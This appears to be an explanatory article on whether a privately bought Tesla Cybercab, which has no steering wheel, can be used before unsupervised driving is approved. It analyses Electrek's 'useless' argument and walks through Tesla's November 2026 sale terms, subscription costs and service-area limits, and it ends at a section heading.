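# Could a privately bought Tesla Cybercab be used before unsupervised driving is approved?

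## What is the Cybercab, and what does "unsupervised" mean?

The Cybercab is a two-seat electric car that Tesla builds near Austin, Texas. It has no steering wheel or pedals, so software has to do all the driving. Tesla designed it as a taxi, and since September 2026 Cybercabs have carried paying passengers in Tesla's Robotaxi ride-hailing service. In November, Tesla began taking orders from a small group of private buyers.

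The owner of a private Cybercab, meaning one that an individual buys for personal use, depends on the driving software for every trip, and therefore on whoever decides where and when the software may drive with nobody watching it. The owner of any other Tesla can turn the software off and drive the car themselves.

### The car

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), a manual for Robotaxi passengers, describes a car with two side-by-side seats facing a touchscreen. A lone rider can take either seat. The doors swing outward and upward, and one opens by itself when the car detects the phone that ordered the ride. The car has no glove box, and the hood does not open. The trunk holds 20.2 cubic feet, enough for two checked suitcases and two carry-on bags. Tesla does not currently let children under 13 ride, and the seats lack the usual anchors for child seats.

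The Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or other manual driving controls. It also has no mirrors, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Collins (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab Isn't Just Missing a Steering Wheel*, explains that its brakes use a small electric actuator at each wheel and no brake fluid, whereas most cars push fluid through hoses to squeeze the brake pads.

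A rider can ask the car to stop. The "Pull Over" command on the touchscreen makes it look for a safe place at the side of the road, which may take a while on a highway. An emergency Stop button between the ceiling lights makes the same request and connects the rider to Tesla's support staff. Tesla tells riders in immediate danger to pull the door lever all the way up as a last resort, which releases the door mechanically and normally makes the car stop in its lane. None of these controls lets the rider steer or choose where the car stops.

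Cameras are the car's main sensors. *'A Storm of Cybercabs'* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report on the launch, contrasts this camera-only design with the rival robotaxis of Waymo and Amazon's Zoox, which add radar and lidar, a technique that measures distance with laser light. Tesla has bet that it can do without them, which makes the car cheaper to build but requires the software to work out more from camera images.

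The Cybercab's range is unlikely to hold a private owner back. Certification documents that the US Environmental Protection Agency published in June 2026 list a 47.6 kWh battery, a 219-horsepower front motor and a weight of 3,113 pounds, as reported in *Tesla Cybercab's full specs are now out* (Vlad, 2026). The car covered 418.2 miles in the agency's laboratory test. The agency usually multiplies such results by about 0.7 to allow for real roads, which gives roughly 292 miles. That is a lot from a small battery, though CleanTechnica's *Tesla Cybercab Specs Are Public* (2026) cautions against comparing a light two-seater with cars that carry five or seven.

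Tesla originally planned for the Cybercab to charge wirelessly while parked over an inductive pad. IBTimes UK, in *Tesla Cybercab Charging Sightings Suggest a Shift in How Autonomous Cars Stay Powered*, later reported a plug-in port on a prototype and described wired charging as the dependable fallback until the wireless equipment is in place. The cars that entered service in September had a concealed port for direct-current fast chargers and did not accept the alternating current that ordinary home chargers supply.

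### From the unveiling to the first paid rides

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, presented the Cybercab on 10 October 2024 at the Warner Bros. studio in Burbank, California. A prototype drove him through the back lot to the stage. "There are no steering wheels or pedals in the car," he said (Fortune, 2024). He promised production in 2026, a price of around $30,000, a long-term running cost of about 20 cents a mile, and first operations in California, according to Domus' *Tesla unveils the Cybercab, its long-awaited robotaxi* (2024).

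Production started in 2026. Tesla announced the first production car on 17 February, and *Tesla rolls first steering wheel-less Cybercab unit off the line*, an article on the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, reported that continuous production would follow in April. Electrek sharply criticised Tesla for building a car with no steering wheel to fall back on before, in Electrek's view, the company had software good enough to drive it.

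Tesla began commercial Cybercab rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, with a small number of cars. It had run its Robotaxi service there since June 2025 with the Model Y, an ordinary five-seat Tesla with a steering wheel and pedals. Those earlier cars at first carried safety drivers who could take over, but a safety driver could not do so in a Cybercab because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Slashdot's *Tesla Launches Steering-Wheel-Free Cybercab Robotaxi In Austin*, which excerpts a Business Insider report, quotes Tesla's vice president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that anyone could take a ride. As late as 22 October, however, every Cybercab Tesla built was going into its own fleet rather than to private buyers, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*.

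### What the person in the car must do

Engineers and regulators sort driving software by a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a system that can drive everywhere in all conditions. The levels that matter for the Cybercab are 2, 3 and 4, which are easiest to tell apart by the duties they leave to the person in the driver's seat.

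At Level 2, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while the person supervises it constantly. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, says that person is driving even with their feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, because they must step in whenever safety requires it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* likewise says, "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving."

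At Level 3, the software does the driving under limited conditions, such as in a traffic jam. The person must remain available to take the wheel if the system prompts them to.

At Level 4, the system still works only under limited conditions, but within them it never requires a human to take over. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* sums this up as "system drives, you ride". PAVE's example is a local driverless taxi, and its chart notes that such a vehicle may or may not have pedals and a steering wheel.

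The sharpest division in the scale is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software perform the complete driving task. That task includes avoiding a crash, which at Level 2 is still the driver's job.

A car without manual controls can't use a Level 2 or Level 3 feature. Level 2 needs someone who can grab the wheel, and Level 3 needs someone who can take over on request. The Cybercab's occupant can do neither, so the car needs at least a Level 4 system to drive at all. A Model Y doesn't, because its owner can drive it by hand whatever software it runs. Newly Possible points out that the levels describe features, not vehicles, so the same Model Y could offer Level 2 driving with one piece of software and Level 4 with another.

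The technical term for "limited conditions" is the operational design domain, meaning the set of circumstances a system's makers built it for. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* lists typical limits, such as certain types of road, speeds, weather, or a prescribed geographic area. Suppose a company builds a Level 4 system for the streets of one city, in dry weather, at up to 45 miles per hour. However well it drives there, it should not drive in heavy snow or one street beyond the edge of the map. This is not a defect, because a Level 4 system is only meant to drive itself within its operational design domain.

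The trips an owner can take in a Level 4 car depend on whether it has a steering wheel. Newly Possible distinguishes trips on which a person may have to drive for safety from trips on which a person may have to drive only to reach the destination. A Level 4 car with a steering wheel can make the second kind of trip, because the software drives the part inside its operational design domain and the owner drives the rest. A Cybercab has no steering wheel, so the whole trip has to fit inside the domain, including the last half-mile and the weather on the way home. Robotaxi riders already have this limit, because the app accepts only destinations within the *service area*, the mapped zone in which Tesla lets its cars drive unsupervised. The service area is the geographic part of the operational design domain, and Tesla can redraw it.

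### Two products under one name

Tesla uses the name Full Self-Driving for two things that leave very different duties to the person in the car.

Customers who buy or subscribe get FSD (Supervised). It steers, accelerates and brakes, often for a whole trip, while the person at the wheel must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla does not use the SAE scale for it, but those driver duties match Level 2, however capable the software is. The California Department of Motor Vehicles similarly said that Tesla's vehicles were not autonomous, and it found the company's earlier use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading, as Asianet Newsable reported in February 2026. Tesla changed its marketing, and the department accepted the change.

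The other product drives the Robotaxi fleet. Tesla says this service also relies on its "Full Self-Driving technology", but nobody in the car has any duty beyond wearing a seat belt and sitting properly. In September the Cybercabs ran version 15 of the software on a modified computer that customer cars did not have. According to Condon, Musk hopes eventually to send fully self-driving software to hundreds of thousands of customer cars in an update. Condon describes what those customers had at the time of the launch as "partial self-driving software". A good trip under FSD (Supervised) is therefore weak evidence about what a private Cybercab could do. Even if the person at the wheel did nothing for an hour, Tesla may have been able to allow the trip only because that person was supervising.

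*Unsupervised driving* means that the software drives and nobody in the car is responsible for watching or taking over. A ride can be unsupervised in this sense while several Tesla employees outside the car attend to it. In its February article, Electrek reported that a second Tesla with a monitor inside followed some Robotaxi rides in Austin that had no monitor in the cabin. Support staff can also speak to riders and may look through the cabin camera during a call. A company can arrange this kind of support more easily for its own fleet than for a privately owned car.

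### Three things that "approved" can mean

To ask whether a private Cybercab is usable before unsupervised driving "is approved" is to ask about three decisions, which three different parties make.

One approval is Tesla's own decision to release driverless software to people who own their cars, and no official has to approve it. On 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month but had not finished the software an individual owner would need, which he expected in "a week or two". Levin reports in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that the missing software was what an owner needs to keep the car from getting stuck where it can't be rescued. Even with that software, the terms of sale limit the car to certain zones and require a monthly subscription.

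Under US federal law, NHTSA does not approve new models before they are sold, so an American buyer has no NHTSA approval of the Cybercab to wait for. Instead, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicle complies with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set out how vehicles must be built and perform, in matters such as brakes, lights and mirrors. Under this system, known as self-certification, NHTSA investigates afterwards if it has doubts. Tesla certified the Cybercab, and NHTSA opened an audit of how it had done so on the day the Austin service began. A clean result would not show that the software drives well, because the audit concerns Tesla's certification under the FMVSS. In Europe, by contrast, Tesla needs approval, and Condon noted that in September it still lacked this in most European Union countries, even for the supervised product.

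The states make the remaining decision, which is whether a car may use their roads with no driver in it. Tesla runs Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel in Texas and Florida, but in the San Francisco area its cars have operated with a person in the driver's seat.

Each of these decisions can go either way regardless of the others. In September 2026, a Model Y owner in Austin had a car with all the manual controls that federal standards have traditionally assumed, and Tesla's own Model Ys were carrying passengers in Texas with the driver's seat empty. The owner still had to watch the road because Tesla had not released the driverless software to customers. A Cybercab buyer could have the opposite problem. Tesla might finish the software for owners within days while the federal audit stayed open, and if the buyer then moved to a state that requires a human driver, the software would work but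 the buyer could not legally use it.

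## What did Electrek argue, and does it follow?

Dow (2026) called the Cybercab "useless" in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, which Electrek published on 21 October, the day of Tesla's third-quarter earnings call. On that call, Tesla executives told investors that they hoped to put Cybercabs in customers' hands by the end of 2026 and expected to release unsupervised driving for customers' cars around the second quarter of 2027. Dow's argument rests on these two dates. If the cars arrive before the software, the first buyers will own cars that have no steering wheel and can't yet drive themselves.

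### What Tesla said on the call

Before each earnings call, small shareholders submit questions through an online platform and vote on them with their shares. Holders of about 1.1 million shares backed a question about when unsupervised driving would come to customer cars. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, answered that the software already running in the Model Y robotaxis and the Cybercab would reach customers with version 15 of FSD. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) quotes him as placing this "somewhere around Q2 next year", or roughly April to June 2027.

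Lambert reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026) that under Elluswamy's plan, owners would first add their cars to a Robotaxi fleet that Tesla manages. The cars would drive unsupervised only where the Robotaxi service already operates. In *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (2026), Mehrotra interprets the plan the same way and notes that Tesla had not yet explained what owners would earn or how insurance would work.

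Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, then said Tesla was "trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of this year", starting with a small number. Before delivering more, it wanted to learn about the matters Elluswamy had raised, which Moravy listed as delivery, ownership and managing driverless cars in customers' hands. Hogan concludes in *End Of The Year* that the first customers will "more or less be beta testers".

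Musk then played down private ownership. "The vast majority of the Cybercab stuff will be essentially Tesla-owned," he said, and he named the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster as the cars people would want to own. Hogan points out that this is far from Musk's earlier pitch that people could buy a Tesla that would pay for itself by giving rides. Musk's remark is about how many people will own a Cybercab, so it isn't evidence about whether the car will work for those who do.

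In October, it was unclear who the "customers" were. Moon (2026), in *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year*, took them to be other transport companies, and Tesla had been looking for fleet buyers. A taxi company with a depot and staff could handle a driverless car's problems more easily than a household could. Tesla settled the question in November by inviting some individuals to place orders.

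### The argument in steps

Dow questioned what use a private buyer could make of a car with no manual controls and "no self-driving software". The article's summary is blunter, stating that buyers "won't be able to use it at all". The reasoning has the following steps.

1. A Cybercab moves only when software drives it, because it has no manual controls.
2. Software that drives with nobody ready to take over has to be at Level 4 or Level 5.
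3. The software that Tesla provides to its customers is at Level 2.
4. Tesla plans to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, and to release unsupervised driving to customers in the second quarter of 2027.
5. Therefore the first buyers will own a car that they cannot use.

Premise 1 has a small exception. ArenaEV's *Tesla's steering wheel-less Cybercab has a secret* describes a virtual controller, built into the car's software, for moving a Cybercab around a depot. If Tesla let owners use a similar tool, they might be able to move the car out of a garage. They would not be able to commute with it, so the premise holds for any ordinary journey.

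Premise 2 is also sound, but Level 4 requires less than Dow suggests. The article describes the 2027 release as the time when Tesla's cars can "drive themselves with nobody paying any attention", but doesn't say where. A Level 4 system only has to do this in the conditions it was designed for, so Tesla can make a Cybercab usable somewhere long before it has software that can drive everywhere.

Premise 3 was true in October, when owners could subscribe only to FSD (Supervised), as Potter notes. But a Cybercab owner could never use that product, so Tesla has to supply a private Cybercab either with driverless software, as it does for its fleet, or with no working driving software. We can't infer which of these a Cybercab buyer will get from the software in a customer's Model Y.

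Premise 4 reports both dates correctly. Taken at face value, they leave a gap of about three to six months between a delivery at the end of December and the software release. But the 2027 date may not apply to the Cybercab. Shareholders had asked about "customer cars", which would include a private Cybercab, but Elluswamy's answer was about adding owners' cars to the Robotaxi fleet, and Mehrotra took it to mean the Model Y in particular. Tesla's fleet Cybercabs had been running version 15 since September, on a modified computer that customers' cars lacked. Version 15 could therefore be ready to drive a private Cybercab unsupervised sooner, even if Tesla needs until the middle of 2027 to get it working unsupervised in cars people already own.

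### The missing premise

The error in the argument is the phrase "no self-driving software". Tesla had not released driverless software for customers' cars, but it was already using such software itself. When Dow's article appeared, Cybercabs had been carrying paying passengers in Austin for almost seven weeks, with nobody on board able to drive. Tesla had 45 Cybercabs registered in Texas on the day the rides began, according to the Business Insider report that Slashdot excerpts, but Tesla did not disclose how many were in service. Whatever its size, the operation proved that a Cybercab could make useful trips with the software Tesla had in 2026.

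The conclusion therefore needs another premise, that Tesla will deliver Cybercabs to private buyers without the software that drives its own Cybercabs. A buyer couldn't use the car without that software, but if Tesla does supply it, the conclusion fails even if all four stated premises are true.

Moravy's answer gives some reason to doubt the missing premise. He said Tesla wanted to learn how to manage driverless cars in customers' hands, and it would learn little about that from cars that sat unused. He also gave the year-end date in answer to a question about unsupervised driving, which suggests he meant cars that could drive. But in the passage Dow quotes, he did not specify what software the cars would have, so a reader on 21 October had to guess.

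Later news partly supports Dow. By Musk's account, the software for individual owners was still unfinished on 3 December, so copying the fleet's software into a private car was evidently not enough. The missing part concerned cars that get stuck, which Tesla's staff can deal with when the car belongs to the fleet. If Tesla had handed over a private Cybercab that day, its owner would have been in much the position the article described.

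However, Musk expected the wait to last "a week or two", not until the second quarter of 2027. Tesla also decides both when to deliver the cars and when to release the software. It could hold the cars until the software is ready, so Dow's conclusion will come true only if Tesla delivers them earlier.

### If the software works only inside the service areas

If Tesla gave private Cybercabs working driverless software but allowed them to drive only inside its service areas, buyers would have a usable car, but its usefulness would depend mainly on where they lived. On the day of the call, the Robotaxi service ran in six US metropolitan areas by Lambert's count, and most of its zones covered small parts of them. Tesla's map showed a Miami zone made up mostly of West Miami and a strip toward Doral and Sweetwater. Inside the zones, the cars kept to low-speed routes and largely stayed off highways.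 A buyer in Miami could commute by Cybercab only if their home and workplace were both inside the zone.

An owner in Austin would have a larger area to use the car in. Lambert reported in Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab* in July that Tesla had extended its Austin map to the entire metropolitan area by the summer. The larger map helped passengers little, because only about 20 cars were running in it. That shortage would matter less to an owner, who wouldn't have to wait for one of Tesla's cars to become available.

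Electrek argued in July that the Cybercab becomes useful only when the software can run it unsupervised at scale and "outside small geo-fenced areas", meaning beyond the zones on Tesla's map. This is a stricter test than whether the car can make a trip, and a car confined to part of Miami fails it however well it drives. Many buyers would share the standard, since people usually expect a car to take them out of town. But it is too strict for someone who makes nearly all their trips within one city and has another way to make the rest, because the car would be limited but still useful to them.

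A more modest objection still holds. Inside the service area, someone who pays the price of a private Cybercab can reach only the places that a Robotaxi passenger can reach for a fare. The owner does get a car that is always available to them and can leave belongings in it.

The limit on where the car can go may also last longer than the delay that worried Dow. The article treats the second quarter of 2027 as when Tesla's cars will be able to drive themselves. Under the plan Elluswamy described, customers' cars would still drive themselves only inside the Robotaxi zones. Lambert had made this point on the same website 14 minutes before the "useless" article appeared. Lambert's criticism is stronger because it would apply even if Tesla met every date it gave on the call.

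### A decade of missed dates

Electrek had good reason to be suspicious of Tesla's dates. Dow writes that every year for a decade, Tesla had usually given the end of the following year as the date for customer cars. Lambert traces the promise to 2016, when Musk began selling customers a car that would eventually drive them to their destination while they slept. *Tesla Seeks To Join The Robotaxi Party With Cybercab*, a comment on the 2024 unveiling by the analyst firm Forrester, likewise refers to "over a decade of missed autonomous driving targets".

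On an earnings call in October 2025, Musk said he expected "no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of that year, as reported in Quartz's *Tesla's record quarter comes with a cost*. He also planned to expand to about eight to ten metropolitan areas by then. The driverless service arrived later than he forecast and was much smaller. Almost ten months after the deadline, Lambert counted six metropolitan areas. In Austin, city officials put the fleet at roughly 50 cars in July 2026, and Electrek's tracking found only about 14 active cars without a human supervisor.

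Some owners who paid for unsupervised driving face more than a delay, because Tesla has acknowledged that their cars' older computer, Hardware 3, cannot support it. Shareholders with about 650,000 shares cast 557 votes for a question about when those owners would learn whether they could get a free upgrade. Lambert reports that Tesla skipped the question on its October call but answered lower-ranked ones.

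This history is a reason to discount both the 2027 date and Musk's "week or two." It also makes the missing premise in Dow's argument easier to believe, because Tesla has a record of taking money for driverless capability years before it could provide it. Those earlier customers could drive their cars themselves while they waited, but a Cybercab buyer couldn't, so a similar delay could leave the buyer with a car they can't use.

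Tesla has already run a driverless service with the Cybercab. It had not done so with its earlier cars when it sold them, and was guessing that their computers would be good enough. A buyer in late 2026 is therefore taking a smaller risk on the hardware than a buyer in 2016 did, at least for driving inside the zones. Tesla's record is still a good reason to expect the release to private owners to be late, but it is much weaker evidence that the release will never come.

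Electrek (2026) had already compared the Cybercab's missing steering wheel in February to a much smaller part, the turn signal stalk. Tesla replaced the stalk with steering wheel buttons on the Model 3 in 2023. Drivers disliked the change so much that Tesla brought the stalk back on a later Model Y and sold a $595 kit to add it to cars without one. Moravy admitted that the company had "deleted too much". In Electrek's view, the Cybercab is the most extreme bet of this kind, and no retrofit can fix it. The comparison shows Tesla's habit of removing controls early, but it doesn't show whether the software is ready. Unlike a turn signal, which drivers need on every trip, a steering wheel matters to a Cybercab passenger only when the software can't drive or isn't allowed to.

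### The July forecast

On 6 July 2026, two months before the first Cybercab rides, Electrek also predicted that the car "won't be sold to consumers in the foreseeable future". It argued that Tesla had plenty of cars but lacked the software to run them. More than 100 Cybercabs were standing outside the Texas factory. In April, Musk had told investors that the need to validate safety was limiting the Robotaxi service's expansion, and that Tesla was holding back until a rewritten version 15 of the software arrived. Tesla then aimed to have that version at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

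Electrek also saw "no scenario" in which Tesla would sell the car to a private buyer before the company could run it without a safety monitor in its own zones. Tesla met that condition on 3 September, when it began carrying passengers in Cybercabs with version 15. It announced its year-end sales target seven weeks later. By mid-November, about four months after Electrek's forecast, it had started taking orders, as Ehsan (2026) reports in *Tesla Just Started Taking Orders for a Car With No Steering Wheel*.

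Electrek correctly expected Tesla to run the Cybercab driverless in its own service before selling it, but its timing looks wrong because it did not expect this to happen so soon. Tesla's record of delays probably contributed to the mistake. When a company has been late for ten years, predicting another delay is usually safe, but that prediction can fail once the company finally has something to release, even on a small scale.

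The article was more accurate about where the car would operate, predicting that in the near term it would run in Tesla's small Robotaxi zones "and nowhere else". That prediction was about Tesla's own taxis, but it also turned out to be true of the cars offered to private buyers, which Ehsan describes as running only where Tesla allows. The sales forecast had not failed completely by early December either, because taking an order is not the same as delivering a car, and on 3 December Musk was still saying that Tesla would make the first few private sales later that month.

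## What did Tesla offer private buyers?

On 13 November 2026, Tesla announced on X that it was inviting "select customers" to buy a Cybercab for personal use. It set the price at $29,990, the lowest for any Tesla so far, as Levin notes in *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*. Buyers must also pay $299 a month for a plan called the Autonomy Subscription.

Tesla's email to invited buyers stated the two main conditions: "Only available in supported service areas. Subscription required for operation." Potter quotes the email in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*.

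The offer weakens Dow's case that the car would be useless, because the subscription mainly pays for driverless software, and the purchase price covers the first month. Under the offer, the car could drive its owner around from the day it arrives, but only in certain places and while the owner keeps paying for the subscription.

### The invitation and the deposit

Tesla has not said how it chooses whom it invites, or how many cars it will sell to them rather than add to its own fleet, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers*. The crowdsourced Robotaxi Tracker counted 278 Cybercabs operating in that fleet in mid-November.

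An invited buyer pays a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit to place an order. A buyer who cancels after learning that the service area doesn't include their office would lose that money. Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, reported that the first cars could reach customers as soon as December. The deposit holds a place in that delivery window, but Tesla doesn't guarantee the date.

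TechSpot took the email to mean that buyers must live in a city with a Robotaxi service. Tesla does not seem to check this before it accepts an order. It invited Marques Brownlee, a YouTube technology reviewer based in New Jersey, and confirmed his order the next day. Malik (2026), in *MKBHD Orders a Tesla Cybercab to Decide Head-Shaving Bet*, notes that Tesla was then delivering only to its Texas markets, so it was unclear where Brownlee's car would go. An invitation therefore does not guarantee that the car will work where the buyer lives.

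### What the subscription pays for

*Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026), an Axios article based on Tesla's initial sales agreements, gives the fullest account of the terms. The $299 covers autonomous driving, the car's data connection, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tires and windshield replacements. Owners have to arrange their own insurance.

Tesla charges $99 a month for FSD (Supervised) on its other models. The Cybercab's fee is three times as high, but part of the difference covers tires, servicing and towing, which a Model Y owner would buy separately.

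A Model Y owner who stops paying for FSD can still drive the car by hand, but a Cybercab owner who stops paying can't use the car on public roads. The same thing happens if Tesla suspends the subscription, which Potter says it may do when an owner violates the agreement. Tesla doesn't refund the unused part of a month.

Tesla can also raise the price. TechSpot reports that the company has to give only 30 days' notice and treats owners who keep using the service after a change in the rules as having accepted the change. Many subscriptions have similar terms, but a Cybercab owner who dislikes a new price can't switch providers, as subscribers usually can, because no other company sells software that drives the car. An owner who doesn't pay would have to leave the $29,990 car parked.

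The day after the offer, Musk posted on X that the fee was "too high" and should match what owners of other models pay for FSD and connectivity, which he put at about $115 a month. Tesla had not lowered the fee by 3 December, when Levin still gave it as $299. Musk's comparison leaves out maintenance and tires. If Tesla lowered the fee to $115 by dropping those from the plan, owners would save less than the new price suggests.

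### Where the car may drive

Potter lists eight cities where Tesla supports the Robotaxi service: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. The service area in each city may be smaller than Tesla's marketing maps suggest.

Florida buyers seem worse off than the list suggests. Deliveries were to start in Austin, and Malik says Tesla would deliver only to the five Texas cities. That fits Anderson's (2026) report in *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990* that Tesla had until then used the Cybercab only in Texas, while Model Ys ran the service in Florida.

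Musk says Tesla will offer the car nationwide as it receives regulatory approval. That would help owners who want to travel or move, but the terms don't commit Tesla to any particular expansion. They let Tesla change the boundaries, so it could shrink a zone as well as enlarge it. If an owner lived just inside the edge of the Austin zone and Tesla moved the boundary two streets inward, the car could no longer drive to or from their home.

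### What the owner may do with it

A Cybercab owner needs Tesla's agreement to lend the car, rent it out or sell it, whereas most car buyers are free to do all three.

Muller reports that owners generally can't lend the car to anyone without riding along, although Tesla can authorize exceptions through its app. This restriction matters more for a Cybercab than for an ordinary car, because a self-driving car could take one member of a household to work and then come back for another. Muller leaves open whether owners will be able to send the car to pick up a spouse or a teenager.

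Owners also need Tesla's permission to sell the car. An owner who transfers it without consent faces a penalty of at least $50,000, about two-thirds more than the car's price, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. For example, if an owner moves from Houston to Denver, where Tesla's list shows no service, the car won't drive there, and the owner needs Tesla's consent to sell it to someone in Houston before leaving. Tesla may well agree, since another subscriber would take over the car, but a buyer can't count on that.

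The ban on earning money with the car is the sharpest change from what Musk first promised. At the 2024 unveiling, he said owners could add the car to Tesla's network, where it would earn fares while they slept or worked. He did not mention a subscription. TechSpot reports that the purchase terms now rule out ride-hailing, delivery work and Tesla's own network. Muller says the ban applies to ride-hailing and delivery work that Tesla has not authorized. The accounts are compatible because Tesla could lift the ban later. It would have to do so for customers' cars to join the fleet, as Elluswamy plans.

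Until then, the owner pays the whole subscription. At $299 a month, it costs just under $10 a day, so a car that cleared $10 a day in fares would have covered it. Musk originally pitched the Cybercab as an investment that might pay for itself, but under the November terms it is a household expense, and its value to a buyer depends on the trips it can make for them.

### The cost over ten years

The first month comes with the car, so an owner who keeps it for ten years makes 119 monthly payments. At $299 each, these come to $35,581, and the purchase price brings the total to $65,571. The table also gives totals for five years and for the fee that Musk said he preferred. All four totals exclude tax, insurance and electricity.

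| Monthly fee | Five years (59 payments) | Ten years (119 payments) |
|---|---|---|
| $299, Tesla's price | $47,631 | $65,571 |
| $115, Musk's preferred fee | $36,775 | $43,675 |

The lower fee would save almost $22,000 over ten years. After eight and a half years at the current fee, an owner will have spent more on the subscription than on the car. Each $10 change in the monthly price changes the ten-year total by $1,190, and Tesla could change the price many times in a decade with 30 days' notice. The totals also assume that Tesla will still support the car in 2036.

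TechSpot notes that the five-year total is higher than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y, either of which an owner can drive anywhere in the country. The comparison is a little unfair to the Cybercab because it includes five years of software and maintenance only for the Cybercab. A Model 3 buyer who wanted FSD (Supervised) for the same period would pay another $5,940, plus tires and servicing. Even so, the Cybercab loses most of the advantage suggested by its $29,990 price, and the Model 3 buyer can cancel the software at any time and keep a working car.

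It may be more useful to compare buying a Cybercab with taking Robotaxis, since both go to the same places. Spread over ten years, $65,571 is about $546 a month. An owner who made two trips every day would pay about $9 a trip, before insurance, electricity and tax. With the $115 fee, this would fall to about $6. An owner who made only one trip a day would pay twice as much per trip. Owners could recover some of the money by selling the car after ten years, if Tesla allowed it.

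### A week in Austin

Austin is the best place to own a private Cybercab because deliveries start there and the service area is large. An owner might, for example, live and work inside that area, with an office 12 miles from home.

The car can easily handle the commute because home and work are both inside the zone. Five days of commuting add up to 120 miles, well under half the car's range. The car can also be used for shopping and visits to friends within the zone, provided that no more than two people are going. The owner may need to charge it only once or twice a week. If private cars have the same charging port as the first fleet cars, charging will require a trip to a fast charger inside the zone.

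Suppose an owner is working from home and their partner wants to take the Cybercab to a dentist across town. The car can make the trip, but the partner can't ride alone unless Tesla has authorized it through the app. Otherwise, the owner has to ride along, or the partner can pay for a ride in one of Tesla's Robotaxis.

On Thursday, the owner has a flight at 7 a.m. The car can take them to the terminal only if the roads up to it are in the service area, which they may not be even though Austin is on Tesla's list. Before the Cybercab's launch, Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, reported that Robotaxi rides were available from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. It is unclear whether Tesla will apply those hours to private cars. If it does, the owner couldn't leave in the car until 6 a.m., which is too late for the flight, and would need another way home from a concert that ended at 11 p.m.

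At the airport, a Cybercab owner might be able to leave the car in the parking lot, like the owner of an ordinary car. A self-driving car ought to be able to go home empty and return when the owner lands. That would save several days of parking fees, but it depends on Tesla allowing private cars to travel with nobody inside.

On Saturday, the owner wants to visit family in San Antonio, about 80 miles away. San Antonio is also on Tesla's list of supported cities, and the car has enough range for the round trip, but it can't go unless Tesla's map covers the road between the two cities. Muller reports that road trips are among the freedoms the agreements restrict or make subject to Tesla's approval.

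For the same reason, the Cybercab can't take its owner to Sunday lunch at a house a mile outside the zone. At best, the owner can ride to somewhere near the boundary and have someone pick them up there.

This owner can use the Cybercab on most days, and it may cover all of their most frequent trips. For other trips, they will still want a second car in the household or a budget for rentals and taxis. Brownlee wrote of his own case, "It's a paperweight if I take this thing home," and he was right, because an owner who lives outside the map can't even commute in it.

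### A bet and a few cars in December

At the Cybercab's unveiling in 2024, Musk said Tesla would sell it for under $30,000 before 2027. Brownlee said in a video that there was no way Tesla would manage this, and promised to shave his head on camera if it did. He later specified that, for him to lose the bet, Tesla had to ship the two-seat car, without a steering wheel or pedals, to ordinary buyers for $30,000 by the end of 2026. Malik reports that Musk confirmed in February 2026 that he accepted the bet.

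The offer of 13 November was $10 under the limit. Brownlee replied that his hair was safe because Tesla had delivered no cars, was selling them only by invitation and was confining them to its Robotaxi zones. He admitted that the last point was not part of the original bet. Musk called him a chicken, and Brownlee then posted a screenshot of his confirmed order. On 23 November, Renesis (2026) reported in *Marques Brownlee shares an update on his Tesla Cybercab order* that Brownlee would "honor the spirit of the bet" if the car shipped by December.

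At Tesla's annual shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said the company would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and sell them more widely "sometime next year". He gave the bet as a reason for the December sales, saying "I do hate losing bets", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move*. He also said Tesla wanted to be cautious about safety and still had to finish the software for rescuing stuck cars.

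Tesla has enough cars to do this. Malik writes that, on a recent factory tour, Tesla said it was building Cybercabs faster than it was adding them to the Robotaxi service, so the production line did not run every day.

The bet makes December deliveries more likely, but it also makes them weaker evidence that the car is ready for private owners. Malik notes that Musk needs to deliver only one Cybercab to one customer to win. Tesla could do that by choosing a buyer who lives in the middle of the Austin zone, near its own staff, and watching the car closely. If the car drove its owner somewhere, the delivery would still disprove the claim that no private buyer could use a Cybercab in 2026, but it would be little help in predicting when an ordinary buyer in Houston could have one. The bet also gives Musk a reason to hand over a car by 31 December even if the rescue software is late, the situation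 Dow warned about.

When Landymore's article appeared on 7 December, the first private deliveries were still to come.

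## How well does Tesla's driverless software work?

A private Cybercab will run much the same software as Tesla's own Robotaxis, so the fleet's record is the best evidence of how the car would perform for an owner. By December 2026, the software was carrying passengers in eight cities in Texas and Florida with nobody on board supervising it, so it can make ordinary trips inside a service area. The record is still too short to show whether the software is as safe as a human driver, and it covers only the streets where Tesla chose to operate.

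### Where the cars drive unsupervised

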